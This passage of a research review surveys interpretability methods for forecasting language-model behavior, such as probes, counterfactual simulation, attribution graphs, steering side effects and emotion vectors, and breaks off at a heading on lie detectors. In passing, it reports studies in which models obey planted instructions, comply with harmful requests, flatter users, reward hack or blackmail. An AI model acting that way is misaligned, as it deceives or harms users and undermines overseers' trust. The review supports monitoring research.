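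| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Confidence clearly predicts correctness better than counterfactual simulation, the causal method, on the longer Harry Potter passages. With new wording, confidence scores 0.739, which is within one standard deviation of counterfactual simulation's score. Counterfactual simulation has its largest lead on PriceTag and the indirect-object task, the tasks whose algorithms researchers know best.

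On familiar prompts, a conventional probe does nearly as well as counterfactual simulation. The probe at the last prompt token averages 0.883, and simulation averages 0.904. The probe scores higher than simulation on PriceTag and UnlearnHP, and confidence scores higher than both on MMLU. The average gap between simulation and the probe grows from 0.02 to 0.15 when the prompts change, as one would expect from the invariance argument.

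The causal method's advantage also depends on how much the prompts change. The familiar RAVEL prompts gave one example of a city and its country before asking about another city, and one set of changed prompts gave two examples from a single country. When both examples came from Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and the best confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation (AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Zimbabwe, accuracy was 82 percent, and the AUROCs were 0.898 for confidence and 0.947 for simulation. With Suriname, accuracy was 72 percent, and the AUROCs were 0.739 and 0.931. The main comparison uses the AUROCs for Suriname, the hardest of the seven countries tested. Choosing changes that cause many mistakes favored the causal method, at least in this task, so milder changes would probably bring a smaller gain.

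### The location and the method

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe by reading from a causal location and by intervening. Comparing the same kind of probe, trained on right and wrong answers, at three locations can help separate the effects of these differences. Huang and colleagues tried the causal location, the last prompt token, and background variables, which shouldn't affect the answer, such as the place where the story happens in the indirect-object task. The averages below come from their results for each setting.

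| Where the probe reads | Familiar prompts | All ten changes | The six changes to PriceTag, indirect object and RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal variables | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| Last prompt token | 0.883 | 0.714 | 0.697 |
| Background variables | 0.735 | 0.684 | 0.682 |

Across all ten changes, probing at the causal location instead of the last token adds 0.067. Replacing that probe with counterfactual simulation adds another 0.081, so the change of method accounts for more than half of the total gain over the last-token probe.

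The average over ten settings understates the benefit of probing at the causal location. The causal probe does no better than the last-token probe in both MMLU settings and both UnlearnHP settings, where it had little room to improve because the search placed the causal variable at the last token. In the other six settings, probing at the causal location adds 0.11.

PriceTag and RAVEL provide the clearest comparison between the causal probe and the last-token probe. On familiar prompts, both probes have an AUROC of 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.895 on RAVEL, so nobody could have chosen between them from those scores. On the four sets of changed prompts, the causal probe averages 0.85 and the last-token probe averages 0.78.

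The indirect-object task with new wording is an exception. The background probe scores 0.749, the causal probe 0.665, and the last-token probe 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Value probing reaches 0.805 in the same setting using the causal variable, so the variable was still informative. But what the causal probe had learned about right and wrong answers did not transfer well to the new wording.

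These probes are only partly causal in the sense used so far. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal probe's scores are almost identical to the last-token probe's, which suggests that it reads the entire activation, not just the part the search found. If so, it is a correlational probe whose location was chosen partly through an intervention. Huang and colleagues also used forecasting success to choose the location, settling on layers around the one with the highest AUROC.

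Value probing is closer to scoring inputs with a causally validated direction, because it reads only the part of the activation that passed the intervention test. It averages 0.745 over the ten changes, slightly above confidence (0.723) and below the causal probe (0.781). It is trained without any wrong answers, which matters when they are rare. However, most of the main reported gain requires running the intervention on every new prompt, not just reading the validated part.

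### The same methods on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both causal methods on newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". The researchers ran the programs to check these verdicts, then tried to forecast which verdicts were right. The causal variable was the model's internal verdict, which they located in a six-dimensional part of the activation. They trained the measures on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on different problems in the other two.

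| AUROC for the model's verdict | Qwen, same language | Qwen, another language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The results for Qwen resemble Huang and colleagues' result. The probe matches the causal methods in the language it was trained on but does worse than they do in other languages. Value probing beats the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 to 0.063. For gpt-oss, neither causal method has a significant lead.

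For Qwen, value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation, so intervening on every new program brought no benefit. In the earlier tasks, simulation had been far ahead. To test whether the gain came merely from using so few dimensions, Campos and colleagues trained value probes on random six-dimensional subspaces of Qwen's activations. These probes scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in a new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for probes on the subspace the search had found.

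A bigger change in the inputs removed the advantage. The researchers also trained measures on LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench, which contains more practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen, all the trained measures fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, below confidence at 0.55. When the benchmarks were swapped, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70 and the probe scored 0.52, but confidence scored 0.67 without any training on activations.

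The causal methods also had no advantage in forecasting whether the program was correct. This is consistent with the search having located the model's verdict and not the program's correctness. Even for verdicts, the gain came mainly from recognizing problems on which the model judges badly. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained measures for Qwen scored about 0.62 in a new language. The causal measures are therefore better for deciding which problems need a closer check than for picking out a misjudged program among several solutions to the same problem.

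### Why control over the answer is not enough

Interchange accuracy does not always indicate which variable to use for forecasting. Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar prompts, variables with higher interchange accuracy usually forecast better, and they state on a poster that interchange accuracy "reliably predicts" whether answers are correct. But in their paper's results, the relation disappears as interchange accuracy approaches 1, and some features in early layers strongly control the answer but forecast its correctness poorly.

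Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Suppose an early layer in PriceTag stores the price itself. Replacing $2 with $6 there will change the answer. But if the model stores the correct price on every prompt and makes its mistakes later, when it compares the price with the bounds, the stored price won't help predict which answers will be wrong.

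In gpt-oss, interchange accuracy was a misleading guide to how well a layer forecasts correctness. In layers 17 to 21, interventions produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time, yet value probing in a new language scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random parts of the activation. In layers 11 and 13, where interventions worked just 54 to 64 percent of the time, it scored 0.56 to 0.68. The later layers may forecast poorly because they hold a firm "Yes" or "No" regardless of whether it is right. In Qwen, however, layers with an interchange accuracy of 95 percent still forecast well.

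Both groups trained the search only on cases the model had answered correctly. This can find a variable that controls the answer, but it provides no examples of how that variable behaves when the model is wrong, so Campos and colleagues chose layers by how well they forecast held-out cases. Work on truthfulness gives another reason to test forecasting directly rather than infer it from control. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions that detected truth across many domains steered the model less well than directions specific to one domain.

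### What the causal methods cost

The causal methods require a plausible algorithm for the task before they can be used. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues had only the step shared by all subjects, selecting an option by its position. They think this is why the causal methods did no better than confidence on familiar MMLU questions. A partial algorithm can still help, as it did with RAVEL, but for a behavior such as deception, it may be hard to say what the variable is or what effect copying it should have.

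The search also needs pairs of prompts with a predicted answer for each intervention, and it took Campos and colleagues several hours of GPU time per layer. Counterfactual simulation then reruns the model for every old prompt it uses, 16 times per program in their experiments. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required. They tried it on two other Llama models, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, but only on familiar RAVEL prompts, so their evidence about changed prompts comes from a single model. Once the search is finished, value probing takes about as much compute per forecast as an ordinary probe.

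### Forecasting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how much a model's internal features contributed to one another and to the output on a particular input, and it needs no algorithm specified in advance. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP using only a few active features at a time. For each reasoning step, they traced contributions back from the output, kept the most influential ones, and summarized the graph with statistics such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from these statistics.

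| Task | Best earlier method | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 from arithmetic, 0.458 from word problems |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 from logic, 0.551 from word problems |
| Word problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 from arithmetic, 0.444 from logic |

Within a task, the graphs forecast errors much better than confidence scores or probes on the average activation, whose AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.57. They transferred poorly between tasks, beating the best earlier method in only one of six cases. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy, which suggests that the classifier learns what errors look like in each task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning. Even in the arithmetic task, where the AUROC was highest, catching 95 percent of wrong steps meant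 flagging 37 percent of the correct ones.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to individual lines of Python, C++ and Java written by the small model Gemma-2-2B-it. It also reports that graphs predict errors better than confidence and other simple measures do. But GPT-4o labeled each line, so the classifier may have partly learned to predict what GPT-4o considers wrong.

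Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

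These two corrections show that particular features contributed to particular errors, but they do not causally validate the classifier's score. That score combines many statistics of the whole graph, and nobody knows what changing only the number of connections would do. The classifier is closer to a correlational probe whose inputs describe the model's computation. It also depends less on the graph's structure than its name suggests. Removing the statistics about connections lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.883.

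## Predicting which rule a model has learned from patterns it may not use

Huang and colleagues forecast which inputs a single model would get wrong. Li and colleagues compared many models that all handled familiar inputs correctly, and forecast which rule each would follow on unfamiliar ones. Their forecasts worked even though ablation did not confirm that the models relied on the patterns used to make them. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, a 2024 workshop paper by the same researchers (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues), had already used part of this work to dispute the common view that only intervention can explain a model's behavior.

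### Two rules that agree on every training string

Each model in the first population reads a string of parentheses and answers true or false. The depth at any point in the string is the number of opening parentheses so far, reading from the left, minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts any string that ends at depth zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero.

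| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training, labeled true |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Training, labeled false |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Test only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on 200,000 such strings of up to 40 symbols. The models had one to three layers and 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. They also differed in width, random seed and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

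On the test strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 answered "false" at least 90 percent of the time, as the nesting rule requires, but only three of them always did. Eighteen one-layer models used a cruder rule based only on the first symbol. In the most extreme cases, changing just the initial weights or the order of the training data shifted the share of "false" answers by more than 90 percentage points.

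In a later revision, Li and colleagues added 79 models of about 19 million parameters that turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because in the training sentences the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules disagree on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds.

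### Heads that track depth

An attention head assigns a weight to each position it can read from. The bracket models produce their output at an end marker, so Li and colleagues looked at which positions each head attended to from that marker. They called a position a violation if the depth there was below zero. In `())(`, the third symbol is the only violation.

A violation-detecting head attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does the same when the last symbol is a violation, but attends more to the other positions when it is not. The string `()))` ends at −2, so a sign-matching head attends more to the third and fourth symbols. The string `())(` ends at 0, so it attends more to every symbol except the third. A head qualified as either type if it showed that type's pattern on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

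For the question models, the pattern was an attention head in the first three of six layers that attends to the main auxiliary from the marker where the question begins. A head counted if it gave the auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head.

### How well the patterns forecast the rule

The simplest forecast is that a model with a depth-tracking head will lean toward the nesting rule, meaning that it answers "false" on more than half of the test strings. Among the 180 bracket models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a detectable depth-tracking head on familiar strings leaned toward nesting. Of all the models that leaned toward nesting, 68 percent had a detectable head. A model can lean toward nesting without one because a transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

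Among the question models, 76 percent of those with the head favored the main auxiliary, as forecast, and 85 percent of those that favored the main auxiliary had the head. These figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head favored the main auxiliary, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Always guessing the main auxiliary would have been right for 67 percent of the models, so the head is informative but far from decisive.

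Li and colleagues also tested the forecasts on bracket models they had not used for fitting. They compared the depth-tracking heads with two alternatives. One used only the model's depth, width and weight decay. The other used general attention statistics defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, random held-out models | AUROC, models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
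|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When results exist for models trained with the same settings, those settings forecast a model's behavior better than any internal measure. They don't help with a new combination of settings, but attention patterns still forecast behavior there, though less well. The question models all shared the same settings, so the settings could not distinguish between them, but the head still reached an AUROC of 0.76.

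The last row of the table bears on whether understanding a model improves forecasts. Li and colleagues chose the depth-tracking heads because the heads look like part of a nesting algorithm, but statistics that require no hypothesis about nesting did at least as well.

### What the ablations changed

To test whether the models used these patterns, Li and colleagues replaced the attention of every head with equal attention to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads became less likely to follow the nesting rule, so attention had been supporting the rule in those models. Models with sign-matching heads became more likely to follow it. Both types of head indicated the nesting rule about equally well, although the test confirmed only the first type as a cause.

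Flattening every head at once cannot isolate which head is responsible for the effect, because a sign-matching head may tend to occur alongside another head that causes it. Flattening one head at a time gave similar but weaker effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average over the test strings.

Sign-matching heads may interfere because every test string ends at depth zero. On such strings, a sign-matching head always favors the positions that are not violations, which draws attention away from the evidence that the string is badly nested. On familiar strings that end below zero, the same head would attend to the violations. This fits one of Li and colleagues' two conjectures, that the head malfunctions when the inputs change. Their other conjecture is that the head is a side effect of learning to nest. They reject the idea that it is left over from early training, since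 weight decay, which tends to remove leftovers, made these heads more common.

The contrast between the two types appears when Li and colleagues sort heads by what they do on the test strings. But when they sort heads by what they do on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. Most of the heads that supported the actual forecast may therefore have been ordinary contributing causes.

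The question models are a clearer example of a forecast without a confirmed cause. Ablating every such head in the 59 models that had one raised the average probability of the main auxiliary on test sentences by 0.2 percentage points in one version of the experiment and lowered it by 0.7 in the other. The 95 percent intervals together run from −2.0 to +0.9 percentage points. All 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences.

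The heads may still matter despite this null result, because other parts of the model may also locate the main auxiliary. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes such cases as a general weakness of intervention experiments. But a researcher who required a direction or head to pass an ablation test would have discarded these heads and lost a useful forecast.

### Why an ablation on familiar inputs is weak evidence

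In the bracket models, flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by about half a percent on average but substantially changed behavior on the unfamiliar test strings. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24 across models, so the effect on familiar strings accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variance in the effect on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings, as in self-repair, but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that a null result on familiar inputs is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

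The one-layer models that judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone can't have been relying on that rule for familiar strings, since it would have given many wrong answers there and they made almost none. They must have had some other procedure for familiar strings, so removing the part that reads the first symbol would probably have looked harmless in any test on familiar data.

The correlation may be weak partly because the experiment measured accuracy. Accuracy near 100 percent leaves little room for differences, and an ablation can greatly shrink a model's margin between "true" and "false" before any answer changes. Measuring the margin might have shown effects on familiar strings that agreed better with those on the test strings. The experiment also provides more evidence about null results than about positive ones, because few of these ablations had a large effect on familiar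 strings.

Interchange interventions can also fail to distinguish between rules that agree on familiar strings. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that carries the model's verdict, and copying it from one familiar string to another changes the answer as predicted. The direction might represent "the counts are equal" or "the string is properly nested". On familiar strings, these are either both true or both false, so both interpretations predict the same result for every swap. The direction would pass the causal test under either interpretation, and the researcher would still not know what the model will do with `())(`.

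Running the intervention on the unfamiliar strings would show which rule the model applies to them, but anyone who has those strings can run the model and see its answers. A causal test therefore helps a forecaster only if its result carries over from inputs she has to inputs she doesn't, and in these models it carried over poorly.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. Realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* explains, recommend believing in the unobservable things that our best theories describe, whereas instrumentalists regard those things as devices for predicting what we can observe. Li and colleagues treat the nesting structure as part of their own scientific model of the network, without insisting that they have found a nesting mechanism inside it. They compare their method to twin studies, which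 geneticists value even though they are correlational. Editing a single gene may be less informative because it can disrupt unrelated processes, and they think ablating part of a network can mislead in the same way.

Much of interpretability starts from the opposite view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as a search for falsifiable explanations that are causal and "ontic", meaning roughly that they describe what is actually in the network. Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* examines the philosopher Ian Hacking's realist view that unobservable things are real if scientists carefully manipulate them to study something else. Researchers who trust a direction because they have steered with it seem to share this intuition. But the dispute here is about whether a forecaster needs to know what the attention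 heads do, not whether they exist.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) respond to a pragmatic school that judges interpretability only by its success on practical tasks. They argue that success on one task supports a conclusion about another only if it rules out rival internal explanations that would also succeed on the first task but fail on the second. Otherwise, a method may stop working when its user had no reason to expect it. Their argument does not require realism, since they say explicitly that it concerns what the evidence can determine and not which entities exist.

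Li and colleagues' results show how choosing a forecaster only by its past success can go wrong. The forecaster that used training settings did best on random held-out models, but its score fell from 0.95 to 0.54 when the settings were new.

An instrumentalist can answer that Li and colleagues discovered this failure without any intervention, by holding out whole settings instead of random models. Joshi and colleagues note that inducing refusal by intervening on activations does not show that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

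The instrumentalist therefore seems right that a pattern can be useful without being a cause, and that it should be judged by its record of predicting behavior under realistic changes. The reply is stronger when no such record exists. Someone with one new model and no comparable models whose behavior is already known has nothing to extrapolate from, so they have to argue from how the model works.

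### Forecasts across a population of models

A forecast about which rule a model has learned depends on the other models used to establish the link. All 270 bracket models saw the same mix of training strings, but Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, varied that mix for models trained on the same task. They estimated how each training string affects the local learning coefficient of each rule, a measure of how tightly the training data constrain the weights that implement it. In theory, training favors the rule with the lower coefficient when both fit the data equally well. The strings that affected the two rules most differently were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Changing how often such strings appeared changed the share of models that learned each rule.

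This affects the 96 percent figure. If fewer models learn to nest, predictions of nesting based on a head's presence will be wrong more often, even if the head is as common as before among nesting models and among the others. A forecaster would have to re-estimate the head's reliability for models trained on different data.

Li and colleagues did not test whether a measure of mechanism would have ranked their models better. The closest comparison comes from image classifiers. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 models by how well they would recognize objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, after training on three other styles. For each class and style they extracted a circuit, the sparse part of the network that produces the prediction, and compared circuits with each other:

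score = average similarity of same-class circuits across styles − average similarity of different-class circuits

A model gets a high score if its dog circuits are similar in photos and cartoons, and different from its horse circuits. The ranking of models by this score correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the unfamiliar style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on familiar images, and 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14 for three standard measures of similarity between activations.

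This is evidence that information about mechanisms can help rank models. Unlike the forecasts for the bracket models, this ranking needs no outcomes from other models. The comparison with activation measures is less convincing than it looks, because Banerjee and colleagues applied those measures to numerical summaries of the circuits, not to ordinary activations. The 0.15 gain over familiar-image accuracy is a better guide to how much the score helps. The score also describes a circuit's structure and is not itself the result of an intervention. When circuits were extracted from only one familiar style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 across three benchmarks.

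### How far this conflicts with Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features forecast better when inputs change is compatible with these results, because they compared answers from one model, while the results here compare different models. Their scores vary from prompt to prompt, so they can rank one model's answers. A depth-tracking head is either present in a model or absent, whatever the input, so its presence can separate models but would rank one model's right and wrong answers no better than chance.

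Their method also relies on the model's usual mechanism being the right one. If the intended rule was nesting, a bracket model that only counts has the wrong mechanism. On `())(`, it would compute its usual verdict and wrongly answer "true", and a check on whether the verdict is intact would find no problem. The training data don't determine which rule was intended, so the researcher has to supply it in the algorithm she tests for.

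The two methods also have different requirements. In their test on random held-out models, Li and colleagues fitted each forecast on 150 models whose behavior on the test strings they already knew. Training that many models is easy when each has 100,000 parameters, but infeasible for the largest language models. They warn that their patterns may apply less to larger models, where chance differences between training runs may matter less and individual attention heads may have less distinct roles. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but they also needed a plausible algorithm for each task.

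Li and colleagues refute the general claim that a measure must pass an ablation test to forecast behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Their one direct comparison of confirmed and unconfirmed causes, between the two types of depth-tracking head, found them about equally predictive. They call the split between prediction and causation in the bracket models an existence proof, not a general result.

Neither approach has yet been shown to work on strong reasoning models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists detecting such failures among the significant challenges for current interpretability. A competition announced in July 2026, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), combines the two questions for olympiad mathematics. Entrants are given a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as new numbers. They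 must forecast whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the last token of the problem reached up to 58 percent accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached up to 69 percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The margins of error, 7.5 and 10 points, are wide enough that the probe may be little better than guessing.

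## Forecasting later actions and behaviors that were not tested

A warning is most useful if it comes before the model acts and covers behavior that nobody has tested. Probes can give some warning of what a model will do later in a response, and some still recognize a behavior in settings unlike their training examples. It is much less clear whether choosing the measure by an intervention test improves such forecasts, because few researchers have steered a model with a direction and then used the same direction to forecast its behavior.

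### Forecasting an action from unfinished reasoning

A probe that forecasts a later action needs training labels for moments when the outcome is still uncertain. How a response ended is a crude label, since the same beginning can lead to different endings. Kortukov and colleagues therefore used probabilities they had estimated by cutting responses off after each sentence and having the model finish them ten times from each point. They labeled the activation at the end of each sentence with the share of those ten endings that showed the behavior.

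They did this for four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviors. Three of the behaviors were multiple-choice decisions, such as whether to take a small reward now or a larger one later. The others were complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in a text, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behavior, between 23 and 88 percent of prompts produced both outcomes within ten responses. On the remaining prompts, the outcome was in effect settled before the reasoning began.

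The probes were linear and used activations from a layer near the middle of the model. They predicted the more likely outcome correctly 64 to 91 percent of the time, with accuracy above 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the base rates. One model, gpt-oss-20b, complied with only about 16 percent of the harmful requests, so always predicting refusal would be correct about 84 percent of the time.

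The average error of the predicted probability is more informative. It was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice decisions and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for the other behaviors. In every combination, it was well below the error from always predicting the average. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the labels, which are shares of ten completions. If the true probability is 0.5, the label differs from it by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to be off by that much.

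Probes trained only on finished answers forecast much worse early in the reasoning. Both sets of probes were correlational and differed only in the moments their training data came from, so the comparison is about when to read a measure and leaves open whether causal validation helps. Steering vectors usually come from finished answers too, but the experiment does not show that they forecast poorly. Kortukov and colleagues also built difference-in-means vectors from finished answers, and many of these steered the models, but they did not use the vectors' scores as forecasts.

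They also used the forecasts to control the models. At each step the model wrote ten candidate sentences, a nonlinear version of the probe scored them, and the program kept the one with the highest or lowest score. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised the share of short-sighted choices from 46 to 89 percent, or lowered it to 5 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, it reduced the rate of following planted instructions from 85 to 58 percent, whereas adding a steering vector ruined almost all the outputs. This is a demanding test of a forecast, because picking the highest of ten scores tends to select sentences that the probe scored too high. But it is not a causal test of what the probe measures, because the program changed the text, and the text can influence the ending by routes unrelated to the probe's direction.

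### Forecasting the side effects of steering

A direction that passes a steering test for one behavior might also be informative about others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B and 67 behaviors, from explaining in depth to detecting harmful intent. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior and accepted it only if steering with it moved that behavior the right way. Between 47 and 52 directions passed in each model.

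They then steered with each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate language model rated every response for all 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a behavior's rating against steering strength measures how much another behavior's direction affects it. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed ratings by about 0.007.

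Many people check for side effects by measuring the cosine between two steering directions. In this experiment, the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found a similarly weak relation for seven behaviors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one behavior on another. The correlation between the absolute values of the two was 0.04.

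Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast for how steering toward A affects B and how steering toward B affects A, but these effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like these, so similarity must get one of the two effects wrong in each of those pairs.

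Ong and colleagues avoid this by representing the steered behavior and the affected behavior differently. They use the steering direction, v, for the behavior being steered and an ordinary linear probe, r, for the behavior that might change. The probe reads a layer four or five layers after the one where steering takes place. A matrix W, fitted by ridge regression on ordinary text, predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one. The forecast is then

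effect of A on B ≈ (W v_A) · r_B

An invented example with two-entry activations shows how this allows opposite signs. Let the steering directions be v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and the probes r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Suppose first that W changes nothing. Then:

cosine of v_A and v_B = 0.6

effect of A on B = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5

effect of B on A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2

The directions are fairly similar, but steering toward B reduces A. If the layers in between halve the second entry, the push along v_B becomes (0.6, 0.4) and its effect on A becomes +0.2. The forecast therefore also depends on what those layers do, which can't be read from either direction.

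To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out each behavior in turn and forecast its side effects without using any steered text. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Its ranking of the side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. These results are modest and cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could recognize reliably. The method also predicts the size of side effects poorly. Someone who already has steering results for other directions can find the largest side effects more accurately by looking at which behaviors usually change most.

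Where two steering directions are available, comparing them gives a forecast based only on causally validated directions. Replacing one of them with a correlational probe improved the forecast in most settings, and adding the map W usually improved it further. The remaining errors came mostly from the probes, since forecasts improved only a little when Ong and colleagues replaced the map's prediction with the actual change in activations under steering.

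These are forecasts of an intervention's effects, and they do not carry over directly to how a model behaves without steering. Under steering, a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. When the researchers rated ordinary responses for the same 67 behaviors, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 percent of the variation. Two behaviors that rise together under steering may therefore be only weakly related in ordinary use.

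### What persona and emotion vectors forecast

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for monitoring and controlling character traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses such vectors to identify which traits a model shows by default, which appear only under steering, and which resist it. The defaults followed the models' training. On 16 of 17 traits for a clinician, the models' default behavior agreed with what experts consider desirable. When the researchers combined two traits, the vectors interfered destructively only if both traits needed steering to appear. The study describes models' tendencies but does not measure how well a vector's score forecasts a particular response. It also leaves open whether the pattern survives further training or holds in other models.

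Anthropic's work on emotions comes closer to a forecast. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors come from fiction, so they were built without data on the model's own choices.

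The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important was rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583. In a separate prompt, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured each emotion vector's score on the words naming the activity. Scores for "blissful" correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and scores for "hostile" at −0.74. Either vector alone therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the model's stated preferences.

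The steering results were consistent with this. Adding the blissful vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, a vector's steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly its unsteered score correlated with the ratings. That figure is probably inflated because the researchers picked the vectors to include both positive and negative correlations. Still, ranking these 35 vectors by correlation alone would have given nearly the same order as ranking them by steering effect, so the steering test would have made little difference to which vectors someone chose.

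The experiment did not include a probe trained directly on the preferences, and such a probe might well have forecast them better. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the emotion vectors influence how often the model engages in blackmail, sycophancy or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Changing these rates by steering is evidence of influence, but it does not identify which unsteered runs will end in blackmail.

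### How lie detectors transfer

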